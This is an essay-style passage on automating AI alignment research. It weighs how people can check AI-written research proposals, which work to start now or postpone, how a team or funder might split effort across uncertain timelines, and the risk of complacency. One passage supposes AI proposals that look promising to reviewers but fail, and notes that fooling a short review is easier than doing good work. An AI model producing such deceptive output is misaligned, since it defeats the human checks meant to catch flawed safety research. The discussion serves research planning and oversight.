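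The commenter concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is "comparably important" to doing alignment oneself. They also thought the two overlap, since "just working a ton on alignment is a great way to automate it". People who want to automate a job usually have to learn what doing it well involves. But the commenter didn't think working on alignment was enough, and wanted people to spend a significant fraction of their time directly on automation.

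Others doubted that AI could supply the missing research at all. One imagined 2^200 proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer, of which 2^100 would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working, and looking for even more promising ones wouldn't help. The numbers are arbitrary, and an AI wouldn't pick at random. One reply was that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but quickly becomes harder in a long review where well-informed critics look for holes.

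Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from bad ones that look good. He added that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because developers can use more computing power to make up for the good ones they lose. A checking method that rejected 99 of every 100 good proposals could still be very useful if it almost never accepted a bad one. Such a method is an easier goal for researchers now than one that is always right.

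One commenter in the same thread guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks that a cipher has to withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. If alignment is similar, an AI that only writes proposals would leave people with most of the work, which is learning how to check them.

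### Work that can't wait

The most urgent tasks are making the first automated researchers trustworthy and finding ways to judge their research before it starts arriving in bulk.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work for people to read. Experimenters would then give these pieces to a second AI and score them by how well it could predict the original research's conclusions. People would have less to check and fewer overlapping papers to combine into one estimate of risk. The new pieces might still repeat a mistaken assumption made throughout the original research, so researchers should test the method on research with known faults before relying on it.

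Keeping records of good research is also urgent, because nobody can recreate them later. Carlsmith worries that alignment has too few examples of excellent work to train AI on. A finished paper leaves out most of the attempts that didn't work, so research teams should also keep their notes, drafts and failed experiments. They should withhold some of this material from AI companies' training data, because experimenters can't test a model on a project whose outcome it has already been trained on.

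Institutions that can slow AI development take years to build, however fast AI systems work. Governments have to negotiate an agreement, pass laws, and hire and train inspectors, usually in that order. Ord notes that political influence is useful for many purposes, so people who build it early lose less if they misjudged the danger. An agency that can inspect data centres would still be useful if the main threat came from misuse of AI instead of misalignment.

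Developers can also prepare to use better AI systems quickly. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an optimistic estimate by Greenblatt, in which AI lets safety researchers work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. That comes to 13 years of work in two, or 11 more than usual. He then supposes that they lose half the benefit to safety precautions, delays in adopting the AI and difficulties in speeding up safety work, which leaves about 6 extra years. If preparation reduced the loss to a quarter, they would gain more than 8 years.

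### Work that can probably wait

The same post suggests postponing projects that need a lot of research and engineering until agents can carry out a detailed plan. Suppose a project would take people T months, and that agents arriving in w months could do it k times as fast. Waiting gets the project done sooner if

w + T/k < T, or equivalently w < T(1 − 1/k).

If a project would take people a year and AI agents would be three times as fast, waiting for the agents gets it done sooner as long as they arrive in less than eight months. People can do other work in the meantime, so a somewhat longer wait could also be worthwhile.

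The best research to leave to AI systems is large numbers of routine experiments, such as comparing 150 ways of training a model to be less sycophantic. Current systems can already do many of these, as Chen and colleagues' experiment showed. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* had argued in 2025 that people could immediately automate many safety "pipelines", meaning processes that humans had already designed, but was much more sceptical about automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas.

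People should still run some experiments, though. Ord points out that some early research helps a field find out which problems are real, win the respect of other academics and keep its supporters interested. Running experiments also helps reviewers learn to recognise bad ones.

### Theory and the philosophy of values

It is less clear whether basic theory can wait. Ord counts foundational research among the projects that can produce large benefits after several years, and even an unfinished theory could give the first AI systems that do research a starting point.

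The need to do steps in order is a weaker reason to start early on theory than on institutions, because theory is mostly thinking, which AI could speed up a great deal. If a theory needs ten steps that would each take a person a year, AI systems working 20 times as fast could finish them in six months, if they were good enough. But theoretical arguments are harder for people to check than experiments, so people may not be able to hand over this work when AI first seems capable of it.

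Carlsmith hopes to start with research that experiments can check and use it to automate the rest. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that experimental science already depends on conceptual work. Scientists may puzzle over a strange result without realizing that one of their measurements rests on a false assumption. To find the mistake, they have to think about what they are really measuring. The reader expected some of the alignment experiments Carlsmith admires to contain such mistakes.

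Carlsmith agrees that people are a long way from understanding enough to build a safe superintelligence, but he asks how much untestable research went into learning to build rockets and nuclear reactors. His point is persuasive for theories that make predictions about existing models. It doesn't answer the reader's objection, because the assumption that led people to design a test can also make them misread the results. Some conceptual work therefore has to happen alongside the experiments, and it makes sense to start with the assumptions that the most results depend on.

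Views on the philosophy of values are similarly divided. Carlsmith thinks safe superintelligence requires AI that can do ethics as well as humans can and is motivated to do it in humanlike ways, but he isn't sure that humans have to make much progress in ethics first. Dickens wants the philosophical questions settled before an intelligence explosion.

Which questions can wait depends on what the AI will be doing. If AI systems stay under human authority, people could leave population ethics for much later, but not the question of what counts as manipulation. A developer that planned to hand moral decisions to AI permanently would have to settle far more questions beforehand.

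### How one team might split its year

Suppose a team has a year to divide between a theoretical problem and a method for checking research written by AI. The numbers are invented. If capable AI researchers arrive in two years, a full year of theory is worth 1 unit, because nobody will have time to build on it. A full year on the checking method is worth 4 units if people can check such research at all, and nothing if they can't. If the AI researchers arrive in ten years, theory is worth 3 units and the checking method only 2, because much of the method will be out of date.

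Let T be the value of a year of theory, and let C be the value of a year on the checking method multiplied by the chance that checking is possible. Suppose the first months on either project are the most productive, so that a quarter of a year achieves half as much as a full year. If the team spends a fraction f of its time on theory, the total value is

T√f + C√(1 − f),

which is largest when f = T² / (T² + C²).

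| Capable AI researchers arrive in | 75% chance that people can check their work | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | About 1 month on theory | 6 months on theory |
| Ten years | Nearly 10 months on theory | Almost the whole year on theory |

If the two dates are equally likely and the chance of checking is 75%, the team should spend about five months on theory. It would do somewhat worse by treating either date as certain.

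The worst case is the top right one, where AI arrives soon and people probably can't check its work. Even the best split then achieves less than half as much as it would if there were a 75% chance that people could check. The team might do more good by helping governments and companies slow down. It could also spend its first few weeks testing how well people check AI-written research on problems with known answers, since the result could change how it should spend the other eleven months.

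### Funding when nobody knows the date

Funders have to make the same choice with less control over the result, because a grant for a new research field may not produce results for years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project would probably finish before it arrives. He recommends a mix of short and long projects, with somewhat more weight on early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

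Early arrival gets extra weight because people will have done less work by then, so each extra bit of work matters more, an argument Ord credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose every doubling of the total work done before AI arrives reduces the risk by the same amount. If early arrival would mean a total of 300 researcher-years and late arrival 10,000, an extra year of work is worth about 33 times as much in the early case. Even with only a 10% chance of early arrival, that case accounts for nearly 80% of the expected value of an extra year's work done now.

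Ord thinks professionals working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and be betting on it. One reader of *Broad Timelines* thought most people should focus on early arrival anyway because, in the reader's experience, work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in August 2026, reports that Ord agrees work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but still wants a balanced portfolio.

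People will need methods for checking research, and records of it, whenever AI researchers arrive. Work that depends on the details of current models is less likely to stay useful. A funder could ask each applicant how much of a project would still be useful if AI researchers arrived in two years, and how much if they arrived in fifteen. Projects that would be useful in both cases should be funded first. The rest of the money could go to some projects that would be excellent in only one, including theory that might take a decade.

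### When expecting help becomes an excuse

People who expect AI to solve a problem later may stop working on it now. Carlsmith responds that people need a detailed account of how to hand over research responsibly, instead of an assurance that the AIs will take care of it. He sees nothing wrong with wanting AI's help, and notes that hardly anyone complains about AI doing cancer research, although critics accuse developers of getting AI to do their "alignment homework".

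A team that follows the rule for postponing projects could become complacent without being lazy. Suppose it expects good enough agents in six months, so it waits. Six months later the agents still aren't good enough, but the team again expects them in six months, so by the same calculation it keeps waiting. After two years it has done no research, even though each of its four decisions to wait was defensible. The team could avoid this by choosing in advance a date to start the research even if the agents aren't ready.

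Carlsmith also warns about the opposite mistake of struggling to automate research with models that aren't ready, which wastes time that a slightly better model would have saved. He also worries that relying on AI could weaken people's own understanding even if the AI behaves well, though he thinks the safety benefits are probably worth that risk. But a plan that depends on human judgement must preserve most of it, so research teams should still do some projects without AI and compare their conclusions with the agents'.

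A company that postpones a problem should write down which system it expects to solve it, what tests that system must pass first, and what the company will do if the system fails. Outsiders could then see whether the company kept to its plan. A company with no plan for failure will be under great pressure to conclude that the system passed.
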